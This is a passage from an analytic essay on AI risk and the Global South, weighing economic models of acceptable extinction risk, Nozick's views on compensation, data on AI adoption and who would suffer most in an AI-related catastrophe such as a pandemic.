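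Researchers and advocates in the Global South mostly ask for a share of the gains from AI and a say in decisions. One coalition, the Global South Alliance, also asks for limits, including red lines for both developing and deploying AI (Derechos Digitales, *Global South Alliance written submission to the UN Global Dialogue*, 2026).

Some politicians want fewer limits on AI, at least for now. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reports that Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning." He said countries first had to be able to seize the opportunities, and that Mongolia was ready to develop AI with partners including China. This message suited China, which was offering developing countries training and infrastructure while seeking more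 influence over global rules.

In 2023 Abungu and colleagues warned that if Southern governments came to believe highly capable AI was crucial for development, they might support weaker international rules and relax their laws on personal data and labour to attract AI companies. Poor countries have used their influence to get cheaper medicines, and that same influence could then make a catastrophe more likely. Abungu and colleagues suggest training conferences to teach officials about the risks, but an official who understands the risks can still think that poverty is the bigger danger.

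Enkhbayar's point is a much stronger objection to some rules than to others. Requiring a licence for every Mongolian start-up that wants to predict the weather for herders would be a burden with little benefit. A rule that slowed the training of the largest models in California would deprive Mongolia only of the benefits those models would have brought it, which may be large or almost nonexistent.

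### When protection means exclusion

A company can face the same conflict over a single model. A new model that is very good at biology could help researchers in Lilongwe breed better maize, but it could also help a terrorist make a virus more dangerous.

If a company publishes a model's weights, researchers in Malawi can adapt the model to local crops and to Chichewa without asking permission, but terrorists can also adapt it for their own purposes. Segun and colleagues note that models adapted with local data are likely to be more accurate and less biased, and also that extremist groups operating in Africa already use open AI tools for propaganda.

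If the company withholds the model from everyone, the farmer and the accountant are equally safe from it and equally unable to use it. This is the fairest kind of restriction, but a company that has spent billions on a model is unlikely to keep it unreleased for long.

The company could also sell the model only to customers it has checked, as Anthropic did when it gave a limited group access to its Mythos model in 2026. The easiest customers to check are large organisations in rich countries with lawyers and long records. The university in Lilongwe may be no more dangerous than a university in Toronto, but checking it takes more work for a smaller sale. Gupta and Reddie make this complaint about the American tiers, which they say rationed access by capital instead of demonstrated risk. They would rather test what a system can do. A company that followed their advice would block nearly everyone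 from getting help with dangerous viruses but let anyone get help with maize.

That would settle many cases, but not those where the same skill is both useful and dangerous. Safety should come first when the alternative is a missed harvest, because a company can make up for a lost harvest but not for a death. But if the model could have found a treatment for a disease that kills children in the farmer's district, withholding it may cost lives too. The company would then have to compare deaths it might cause with deaths it might prevent, possibly of the same people.

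Some kinds of access make people safer. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Oromo, and it takes an Oromo speaker to find that out. A company could keep a model off the market and still give access to testers at an African institute like the one Segun and colleagues propose. This would give the exposed countries some protection and a small say, but no share of the gains.

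Who writes the restrictions also affects how people receive them. Abungu and colleagues warn that governments that have to fight for a place in the talks will be suspicious of whatever the talks produce. If a company in San Francisco decides alone that Malawi must wait for a model, Malawians can reasonably suspect that it is protecting its business. They would have less reason to think so if their own government had helped write the rule.

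## How much risk a person would accept for a share of the gains

If Malawi's government did help to write such a rule, it would have to decide how much danger the gains from AI are worth to its people. Decker and Häggström both guess what people would say, while economists try to calculate it. They assign a number, called utility, to how good a person's life is at a given income. They then find the person's acceptable risk, which is the chance of death at which the gamble stops being worth taking. Acceptable risk resembles Aaronson's Faust parameter, except that it is calculated from the size of the gain rather than found by introspection.

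### Jones's model

The best-known calculation is by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, he imagines an AI that, each year it runs, raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it before switching it off for good. Jones admits that he made up the 1 percent.

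Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones uses the usual American figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. That is about six times what an average American consumes in a year, so society should switch the AI on. Doubling the yearly risk to 2 percent would lower the limit to five times a year's consumption, and society should then never switch it on.

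As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of life matters more, so at some point they should stop running the AI. The stopping point depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with risk aversion, or γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of income improves a person's life as much as the doubling before it. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the last, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57 percent richer and would have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

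In a second model, society makes the choice only once. AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. Jones also considers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich overnight, and one that halves the yearly chance of dying, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

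| Value of each doubling of income | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite income | Infinite income, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half the last (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter of the last (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth adds little in the lower rows because utility there has a ceiling. On a scale where death scores 0 and an average American life today scores 6, no income can raise anyone above 7 if γ is 2, or above 6.5 if γ is 3. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and gives it as a reason to prefer higher values of γ.

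Longer lives raise the risk a person would accept much more than extra money does, because extra years do not lose their value as extra dollars do. Bostrom's 97 percent comes from a similar comparison that counts only years of life.

Everyone in these models receives the same growth and the same medicine. A planner who used the table on the farmer's behalf would assume that the farmer's income will rise tenfold every 23 years, as fast as incomes in Toronto. The table is a guide for someone who gets an average share of the gains, and the farmer doubts getting one.

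### Later estimates

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an online summary and extension of Jones's paper, points out that Jones's simplest model has no growth once the AI is off. If the economy would grow by 2 percent a year anyway, there is less reason to take the risk, and in one of Houlden's cases the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. He also considers a pause before society starts running the AI. If safety research removed a tenth of the remaining danger each year, a five-year pause would cut a yearly risk of 1 percent to 0.6 percent, so a risk low enough to accept can still be higher than necessary.

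The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a much stricter answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume that AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year, and that each doubling of income is worth about 70 percent as much as the last (γ = 1.5). The highest acceptable one-off risk of extinction is then 0.28 percent. If each doubling is worth the same as the last (γ = 1), it is about 45 percent.

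Growiec and Prettner's stricter figure, 0.28 percent, depends heavily on how they measure income. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to stay alive. That looks like one person's yearly consumption in dollars, with the minimum set at $1 a year. In their formula, anyone that far above the minimum is already close to the ceiling on wellbeing and has almost nothing to gain from more money. With a minimum of $2 a day, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of nearly 8 percent. Growiec and Prettner are right that ordinary assumptions leave little room for risk, but 0.28 percent is too precise.

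### The farmer and the accountant

A simpler calculation, meant only as an illustration, can treat people differently. Suppose AI will either kill a person or change their income once and for all. The gamble is worth taking if

(1 − *d*) × *u*(income with AI) ≥ *u*(income now)

where *d* is the chance of death, *u* is utility, and being dead has a utility of zero. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

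*d*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − *u*(income now) / *u*(income with AI)

Jones's figures for γ = 1 give a utility of *u* = 6 + ln(income), where ln is the natural logarithm and the accountant's present income is set to 1. If AI made the accountant ten times richer, utility would rise from 6 to 8.3, and the accountant would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28 percent. If the farmer has a twentieth of the accountant's income, the farmer's utility is 3.0.

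| What AI does to the person's income | Accountant's acceptable risk | Farmer's acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Raises it by 5% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Doubles it | 10% | 19% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 28% | 43% |

If both incomes grow at the same rate, the farmer should accept more risk than the accountant. Jones makes the same point about people in the poorest countries, and it supports the case for faster AI. But if AI makes the accountant ten times richer and the farmer only 5 percent richer, the accountant should accept a risk of 28 percent and the farmer 1.6 percent. So whether poor people should accept more risk from AI than rich people depends on how the gains are divided.

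The shares need not be close to equal. Suppose the accountant earns $40,000 a year and the farmer $2,000. The accountant would accept a 28 percent risk for a tenfold rise in income. The farmer would accept the same risk if the farmer's income rose to about $6,300. The accountant would gain $360,000 a year and the farmer $4,300, a little over 1 percent as much.

By the same reasoning, a drug that gave the farmer 50 more years of life instead of 40 would justify a 20 percent risk, slightly more than a doubled income would.

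*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) finds a similar pattern when the danger is losing income instead of dying. In its model, a household that cannot buy a share of the gains may veto AI development even when society would benefit overall. Payments from the owners of AI can persuade the household to accept it. These payments work much better if AI makes the economy ten times larger, because the owners then have far more to share while the proportion lost in the transfer stays the same.

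### What the calculation leaves out

The farmer's 43 percent depends on the formula's doubtful assumption that the farmer's present life has half the utility of the accountant's, which would leave the farmer with less to lose by dying. If the farmer values being alive as much as the accountant does, both start from a utility of 6, and a tenfold rise justifies a 28 percent risk for each of them.

Other values of γ make this problem worse. If γ is 2, Jones's American figures give a utility of zero or less to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and they plainly do not think they would be better off dead. A serious figure for Malawi would have to be based on what Malawians give up to avoid small risks of death.

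The calculation also considers only the person's own interests. A father might take a dangerous job in a mine to pay his children's school fees, because they would survive if the roof fell in on him. He has much less reason to take a risk that would kill them too. Jones concedes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people would be more cautious about extinction. Growiec and Prettner, who discuss the difference between the two risks in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), agree that people may accept more danger for themselves than for humanity, since having children is a kind of insurance against one's own death.

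Giving more weight to future people can lower or raise the risk a planner would accept. If AI brings infinite wealth but no longer lives, Jones finds that more concern for the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because longer lives mean that more people are alive at any time and his planner adds up the well-being of all of them. In a simpler example, a planner who could double everyone's lifespan would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction, but a farmer who wants the grandchildren to grow up has no obvious reason to accept that risk.

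Even a correct figure would not give a company permission. The accountant might be happy to sell a car for $20,000, but a stranger who drives it away and leaves $20,000 on the doorstep has still taken it. Growiec and Prettner expect that political leaders or the heads of AI companies will decide whether to take the risk, and that these people fear extinction less than most people do.

### Paying for a risk that nobody agreed to

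Robert Nozick, who doubted that rights could apply only above some probability of harm, considered cases like the stolen car in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that one person's gain cannot make up for another's loss, because each has a separate life. He would therefore not have let Jones's planner decide by adding up everybody's well-being. But he thought that people may sometimes do things to others without permission if they compensate them.

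Nozick distinguished two levels of payment. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off. Market compensation is the price the two sides would have agreed on beforehand, which is usually higher. If the car is worth $20,000 to the accountant and $30,000 to the stranger, full compensation lets the stranger keep the whole $10,000 gain, which Nozick thought unfair. The formula for acceptable risk has the same defect, since it gives the point at which a gamble is only just worth taking. A company that gave the farmer only enough to reach that point would keep all the remaining gains.

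Nozick also gave reasons for banning some acts even when the victims would be paid. A person who slips, breaks an arm and collects $2,000 may feel lucky, but someone who hears that a stranger may break their arm next month and pay them $2,000 will spend the month in fear. And if no payment could make up for an injury, a rule that permits the act only if the victim is fully compensated in effect forbids it. He thought some acts might go ahead without permission, mostly those where asking would be impossible or extremely expensive. An AI company that endangers eight billion people could claim this exception, though many of them would be afraid if they knew about the danger.

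Nozick saw three possible policies for acts that risk harming someone. Society could forbid the act, allow it if the people harmed receive compensation, or allow it if everyone exposed receives compensation. He thought that paying everyone exposed might be the fairest, but that working out and delivering all the payments would be enormously cumbersome. He also discussed a proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried, in which people let each other impose the normal risks of life. Nozick objected that a child who dies from such a risk never gets the benefit of imposing risks on others. The farmer, who imposes no comparable risk on anyone in California, has a similar objection.

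He was clearer about who should pay. If the benefits of flying justify an airport's noise, the people who benefit should actually compensate the neighbours, for instance by soundproofing their houses. He also thought that neighbours who stop a factory from using a dangerous process need not compensate its owner for the lost profit. On that reasoning, people who stopped a company from training a dangerous model would owe it nothing.

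### When nobody is left to pay

Death was the hardest case for Nozick, because the victim cannot collect compensation. He suggested that people at risk could sell the right to that compensation in advance. If a chemical company must pay $1 million to the estate of anybody its plant kills, and each neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, a neighbour could sell the right to the payment for up to $1,000 and spend the money while alive.

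This would not work for extinction, because nobody would buy the farmer's right if they could never collect on it. Even after a smaller catastrophe, paying $1 million for each of 50 million deaths would come to $50 trillion, which no company could pay. The remaining option is to pay everyone exposed in advance.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's economic output per person. Paying 340 million Americans that much to accept such a risk would cost $34 trillion, so a company that had to pay would have a strong reason to make its models safer instead. Jones thinks spending at least 1 percent of national output a year to reduce the existential risk from AI would be justified in most of the cases he considers, even for people who put no value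 on future generations.

By the same reasoning, the farmer, with an income of $2,000 and 40 years left to live, would need about $2,400 as full compensation for a 1 percent risk, a fortieth of the American figure. The sum is smaller because the farmer has less money, so a little makes a large difference, and not because dying would be a smaller loss in any moral sense. Market compensation might be much higher, since a farmer who could refuse would have no reason to settle for the lowest acceptable sum from a company that expected to earn trillions.

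If γ is 2, the ceiling on utility means that no amount of money could compensate the accountant for a risk above one in seven. Compensation for a 10 percent risk would require tripling the accountant's income, and no payment would be enough at 25 percent, the top of the range that Amodei gave in 2023. Paying people in advance can therefore be a reasonable answer to a small risk, but not to one as large as some people inside the companies believe they are taking.

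Early payment also matters. A company might promise the farmer a share of whatever superintelligence earns, and a large enough share could make the gamble worth taking, but the farmer would receive it only if the gamble succeeded. If payments started now, the farmer could put a metal roof on the house and send a daughter to secondary school, and would have had those things even if the catastrophe came ten years later.

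## Who benefits from AI so far

No AI company pays people for the risk it imposes on them, so any benefit they have received must have come from using AI or from someone else's use of it. Researchers can count users fairly well, but they know much less about gains that reach people who have never used a chatbot. This is why estimates of how many people gain nothing can range from two billion to seven billion.

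### Two billion people offline

In November 2026 the ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of humanity, use the internet and two billion do not. The share online is 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income countries, including Malawi. A year earlier the ITU had put the low-income figure at 23 percent, according to Developing Telecoms. Nine points would be an unusually large real increase for one year, so some of the rise probably comes from better data or from changes in which countries count as low-income.

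Nearly all of the two billion people who are offline live in poorer countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, a study of AI and development, gives the population of low- and middle-income countries as 6.8 billion, which leaves about 1.5 billion people in high-income countries. If 7 percent of those are offline, they make up only 0.1 billion of the total. In 2026 the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, counted 810 million women and 595 million men in low- and middle-income countries who were not connected. Their total of 1.4 billion is lower than the ITU's figure largely because the GSMA counts only adults.

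Most people who are offline live within range of a mobile network. The ITU estimates that 97 percent of the world's population is covered by at least a 3G network, so even if everyone without coverage is offline, they make up only about one in eight of the people offline. Price is one reason people with coverage stay offline. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1 percent of average income, or about three weeks' income a year, compared with 1.2 percent worldwide. Only 57 percent of people aged ten or over in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind.

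An AI subscription at $20 a month would cost 12 percent of the farmer's $2,000 annual income and 0.6 percent of the accountant's $40,000. Free versions still require a device, a connection and the ability to read the answers. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, 32 percent of schools had no regular electricity in 2024, according to the World Bank, and across the region 89 percent of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. Developers can remove some of these barriers by letting people talk to a model over an ordinary phone call.

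Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* lists language among the basic conditions for using AI, along with electricity, internet access and skills. Better models can quickly lower the language barrier. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) attributes faster adoption in Asia partly to models getting better at Asian languages. But Chichewa has far fewer speakers than Japanese or Thai, and most Chichewa speakers have little money to spend, so companies have less reason to improve their models for it.

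### Who uses AI

Microsoft regularly estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during a given period. It bases these estimates on anonymous records of activity on its own software, adjusted for differences between countries in operating systems and devices. The 2025 figures below come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026). The 2026 figures come from a summary of Microsoft's September release by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

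| Period | Global North | Global South | World | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 1.75 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes a widening divide because the gap between the North and the South has grown from 9.8 percentage points to 12.6. Proportionally, though, the two groups' rates have grown at almost the same speed. The South gained about three points in a year, and at that pace it would need four more years to reach the North's present rate.

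The estimates have weaknesses. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft has limited coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft presumably also has better data on Windows computers than on cheap Android phones, which most people in poor countries use to go online, so its figures for Africa must depend heavily on the adjustments. The estimates also count anyone who asks a chatbot one question in three months as a user.

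About 5.4 billion people are between 15 and 64, so a rate of 18.8 percent means roughly one billion users. The two regional rates average out to 18.8 percent only if about a fifth of these people live in the North, which means Microsoft must count China in the South. The South then has about 700 million users and the North about 300 million. The World Bank likewise found that more than half of the people using ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 were in developing countries. Treating "people in the Global South" and "people who get nothing from AI" as the same group therefore misclassifies several hundred million people.

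Few people in the poorest countries use ChatGPT. The World Bank estimates that by April 2025 nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, but only 0.7 percent of those in low-income countries. Middle-income countries came in between, at 5.8 percent for the richer group of them and 4.7 percent for the poorer. Only about 23 percent of people in low-income countries were online that year, so fewer than two in every 1,000 people there were using ChatGPT, while the figure in high-income countries was about 230.

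Those estimates come from website traffic. They leave out other models, badly undercount China, and may count a person with a phone and a laptop twice, which inflates the figures for rich countries most. They are also more than a year and a half old. But even if the figure for low-income countries were ten times too low, 98 in 100 people there would still not be using ChatGPT.

An internet user in a high-income country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country. The greater share of office work in high-income countries explains only part of this gap, because the share of jobs in which AI could be useful was three times as high there.

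The World Bank also surveyed businesses in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand in 2026. On average, 20 percent had recently used an AI chatbot in their work, compared with 34 percent in the United States. Even among Nigerian firms that mainly kept their records by hand, 21 percent used AI in some form. But the survey covered only registered businesses with at least five workers, in manufacturing, construction and services, so it left out farms. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves.

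Microsoft's count of AI users would also include people who don't benefit from it. In Kenya, researchers gave small business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp that answered questions about stock, customers and marketing. Owners who were already doing well improved their results because they pressed the adviser for suggestions that suited their business. Struggling owners tended to follow its generic advice and did worse.

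### Gains for people who never open a chatbot

The best-documented gains in poor countries come from narrow tools that other people run. In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers received AI weather forecasts and changed their plans. Some spent up to a third more on their farms, which is a gain only if the harvest covers it. Others saved as much as $560 each, which would be more than a quarter of the Malawian farmer's yearly income.

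In Ghana, pupils practised mathematics with Rori, an AI tutor that works by text message on basic phones. Two half-hour sessions a week for eight months produced nearly a year of extra learning, at a cost of about $5 per pupil. In a randomised trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about their health and sought care more often. Kenyan courts used a predictive model to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, which raised the chance of a settlement.

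Most of these projects measured intermediate results rather than final benefits. Clinics in Bangladesh used AI to screen nearly 40 percent more patients a day for diabetic eye disease, but screening prevents blindness only if patients then get treatment. The World Bank found that just 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of their care.

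Some tools made things worse. A medical assistant in Nigeria recommended too many laboratory tests because it had learned from practice in rich countries. In Bangladesh, a system that used mobile phone data to find poor households for cash payments was less accurate than traditional methods.

Frontier AI companies can take only part of the credit for these successes. Governments in lower-income countries overwhelmingly buy predictive AI, such as systems that forecast rain or flag suspicious contracts. Many of these systems are far smaller than the models that might cause a catastrophe, and some don't build on them at all. Nuru, an app that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers do, runs offline on a phone. Chatbots and tutors are more closely connected to the leading models because developers often adapt them from large models. To count the Telangana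 farmers as beneficiaries, a company would have to show that its own models had helped them, not just AI in general.

AI lending could reach people whom banks have ignored, which would be evidence against Lechuga López and Lara's fear that automated systems will overlook anyone with few records. In Kenya, the mobile-money service M-PESA used AI to assess 18 million people without bank accounts, based on their payments and phone credit. This helps traders who take payment by phone but not farmers paid in cash. The World Bank warns that such lending will exclude smallholders unless the data cover their transactions.

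For several of the most important indirect gains, researchers have only expectations so far:

- **Medicines.** AI can suggest new drugs faster, but the World Bank points out that a company may then lack the capacity to test them on people. Until a drug has passed its trials and reached a clinic at an affordable price, it belongs among the benefits that Hansson calls hypothetical.
- **Cheaper software.** In one trial, programmers with an AI assistant finished a task in 56 percent less time. This says little about whether their customers paid less, or whether any of those customers were in Malawi.
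- **Public services.** Forecasts and court assignments have improved in particular places, but the World Bank says that definitive evidence of better services at scale is "hard to find". It says the same of faster growth and of more and better jobs.

Some countries also gain by supplying the industry. Developing countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, account for about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems. Neither Malawi nor any other low-income country is among the leading exporters. Kenya supplies data labellers instead, and in 2023 some of them earned barely more than the country's minimum wage of about $1.20 an hour.

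### A decade or a century

The World Bank said in a press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), that developing countries could achieve in ten years what might otherwise take a hundred, provided their governments quickly close gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and institutional quality. The growth estimates in the full study are much more modest.

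Economists usually estimate AI's effect on productivity from how much it speeds up particular tasks and how large a share of the economy those tasks make up. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated this way that AI would raise American productivity by a total of only 0.66 percent over a decade. Others with more optimistic assumptions got larger figures. When researchers extended the method to 52 countries, the expected gain in advanced economies was more than double the gain elsewhere, and lower adoption there explained about two-thirds of the difference.

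In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises growth in the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year in emerging and developing economies, and from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced ones. After ten years, developing economies would be about 8 percent larger than without AI, a gain equal to about two years of their ordinary growth. Advanced economies would be about 26 percent larger. Poorer countries would still grow faster than rich ones, but by 1.3 points a year instead of 2.9, so they would catch up more slowly.

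These figures assume that AI use stays at its present level. The promise of a century of progress in a decade depends on much wider use, so the figures don't refute it, but they do show how much would have to change. The UNDP reportedly hopes for two to four extra percentage points of growth a year from AI and other digital technologies, which is several times the World Bank's best case of 0.8. The poorest countries aren't preparing for much change either. By June 2026, more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

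### People who have lost by it

The clearest losses are in office work that rich countries send abroad. About 1.3 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and similar businesses. The World Bank reports that clients of one large online freelancing platform sent 39 percent fewer jobs to developing countries in 2025, and the drop was concentrated in work that AI can readily do. In South Asia, generative AI has reduced monthly job advertisements for the white-collar occupations most open to replacement by about 20 percent.

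The losses are smaller outside those occupations. A study of job advertisements in 84 economies found that ChatGPT had clearly reduced hiring for work that AI could replace in rich countries, but the effect elsewhere was too small to distinguish from zero. Some research suggests that AI could increase outsourcing by making overseas workers more productive. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in rich ones.

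Few of those jobs are in maize fields. The farmer might still lose income if a daughter in Lilongwe lost her office job and stopped sending money home. The people most directly affected, such as call-centre workers in Manila, usually have internet access and often use AI themselves, so a count of people offline leaves most of them out.

### Hopeful people and dangerous AI

People in several middle-income countries are more hopeful about AI than people in most rich ones. In a 2024 Ipsos poll of 32 countries, 83 percent of respondents in China, 80 percent in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the World Bank reports that many citizens in Latin America, as in the United States and Europe, worry about jobs, privacy and biased decisions. It describes African policymakers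 as enthusiastic about better public services but anxious that AI will widen the digital divide. Businesses it surveyed expected AI to make them much more productive and to have a positive effect on employment.

Ipsos polls people online, and in poorer countries its respondents tend to be richer, more urban and better educated than the general population. The World Bank's survey covered managers of registered firms. Both surveys miss people with no internet access or registered business, who have the most reason to complain about missing out.

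The hopeful answers make it harder for anyone in California or Brussels to claim that the Global South wants AI stopped. They also matter for judging how much risk is acceptable, since that rises with the gain a person expects.

Ipsos asked about products and services, and a person can like a translation app while strongly opposing a 1 percent chance of extinction. To learn whether hopeful people would accept the danger, a pollster would have to give each respondent a probability of catastrophe and a realistic personal gain, and then ask.

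### How many people gain nothing yet

If 6.3 billion people are 76 percent of humanity, the world population is about 8.3 billion. Microsoft's rate gives about one billion AI users aged 15 to 64, but it does not cover the 2.9 billion people who are younger or older. If they used AI at half the working-age rate, they would add nearly 0.3 billion users, so the total is somewhere between 1.0 and 1.3 billion. The number of people who receive no benefit then depends on what counts as a benefit.

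| Who counts as gaining from AI | People who gain | People who gain nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who use generative AI | 1.0 to 1.3 billion | 7.0 to 7.3 billion |
| Users, plus one other person for each of them | 2.0 to 2.6 billion | 5.7 to 6.3 billion |
| Everyone who is online | 6.3 billion | 2.0 billion |

The top row is too strict because it leaves out people who benefit from someone else's use, like the accountant's daughter. The middle row allows for them, but its figure of one extra person per user is only an assumption.

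The bottom row overstates the number of beneficiaries because it includes everyone with an internet connection. Nearly all of them have probably gained something, since search engines, translation and spam filters use AI, but a labourer who watches videos on a cheap phone has gained very little compared with a risk of death. The row also counts everyone offline as gaining nothing, although some receive forecasts or health checks that depend on AI. If such programmes already helped 200 million people offline, 1.8 billion would remain without any benefit.

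People who use AI but are worse off on balance because of it, like the translator, also belong in the group. If one user in 20 were in this position, they would add only 50 to 65 million people, too few to change any of these totals much.

A fair estimate of the number of people who receive no benefit from AI is therefore just under two billion to about seven billion, or between a fifth and nearly nine-tenths of humanity. If only gains large enough to notice count, the number is probably closer to six billion than two. The lower figure is falling slowly. The ITU counted 2.1 billion people offline in 2025 and 2 billion in 2026, and at that rate everyone would be online by the mid-2040s.

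## Who would be hurt most by an AI catastrophe

The billions of people who gain little or nothing from AI may also be in more danger from it than those who benefit. If so, the farmer in Malawi has a stronger claim to protection than the accountant in Toronto even on the danger view. Whether the farmer is in more danger depends on the kind of catastrophe.

### Extinction, war and collapse

Human extinction would kill everyone, so that danger is equal by definition. Money would hardly help, because the bunkers some very rich people have built are useful only in a catastrophe that some people can survive.

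A catastrophe that left survivors could be worse for an accountant in Toronto than for a farmer in Malawi. If AI helped to start a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, Toronto might be a target, while there is no obvious reason to target Malawi's capital, Lilongwe. But most of the deaths would come later. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that smoke from such a war could ruin harvests for years and kill more than five billion people. The farmer would have the advantage of growing food, but Malawi is too poor to outbid other countries for whatever food was left.

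A long collapse in trade would have equally mixed effects. Toronto depends on gas, electricity and food brought in by lorry to get through January. A Malawian village with its own maize, wells and firewood might be barely affected in the first month, but by the next planting season it would be short of fertiliser, most of which Malawi imports.

### A pandemic

Some of the best evidence on how deaths in a severe pandemic would be distributed comes from the flu of 1918 to 1920. In a 2006 article in *The Lancet*, Christopher Murray, Alan Lopez and colleagues used data from places with good death registers to calculate how many more people than usual died in those years. The extra deaths came to 0.2 percent of the population in Denmark and 4.4 percent in India, and income per head explained much of the variation between places. The researchers estimated that a similar virus in 2004 would have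 killed about 62 million people, 96 percent of them in developing countries.

Developing countries had about five-sixths of the world's population, so most of the deaths would have happened there even if everyone had faced the same risk. But a 96 percent share of the deaths implies that the average person there was about five times as likely to die as the average person in a rich country (roughly 1.1 percent against 0.23 percent).

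The estimate is based on the 1918 flu, when doctors had no antibiotics, which can now cure many of the bacterial lung infections that killed flu patients. Better treatment should lower the total number of deaths, but it could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, because a patient in Toronto is much more likely to get the right antibiotic, and oxygen, in time. When COVID-19 arrived, Malawi had about 25 intensive-care beds for more than 17 million people.

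Deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic seem at first to contradict Murray and colleagues. The World Health Organization estimated that about 14.9 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021. High-income countries had 15 percent of those deaths and about 16 percent of the world's population. Lower-middle-income countries had 53 percent of the deaths and a little over 40 percent of the population. But low-income countries such as Malawi had only 4 percent of the deaths, with about 9 percent of the population.

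The low COVID-19 death estimates for some African countries may partly reflect bad data, since many African countries don't register most deaths and the WHO had to rely on models for them. Age matters too, because COVID-19 mostly killed old people and half of Malawi's population is under about 18. But Andrew Levin and colleagues estimated in *BMJ Global Health* in 2022 that an infection was roughly twice as likely to kill a person of a given age in a developing country as in a rich one.

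The 1918 flu killed large numbers of young adults. Someone who used AI to design a virus to kill as many people as possible would have no reason to spare the young. Malawi would then lose the protection that its young population gave it against COVID-19, and the result could look more like the 1918 estimate.

Late vaccines would add to the death toll. Africa received only a small share of COVID-19 doses in 2021, and people died as a result. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year, and that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its population by the end of 2021. With a deadlier virus, far more people would die from the same delay.

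Distance from the rest of the world can protect people, but usually only if a government acts on it. In 1918 the American governor of eastern Samoa kept infected ships away, and the islands seem to have had no flu deaths. In neighbouring western Samoa, the New Zealand administration let a ship from Auckland land its sick passengers, and about a fifth of the population died. Malawi has land borders and depends on lorries from its neighbours, so it could not close itself off for long.

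The gap would also shrink if the virus killed nearly everyone it infected, even those treated in hospital. The accountant would then have little advantage except being able to work from home.

### Attacks on computer systems

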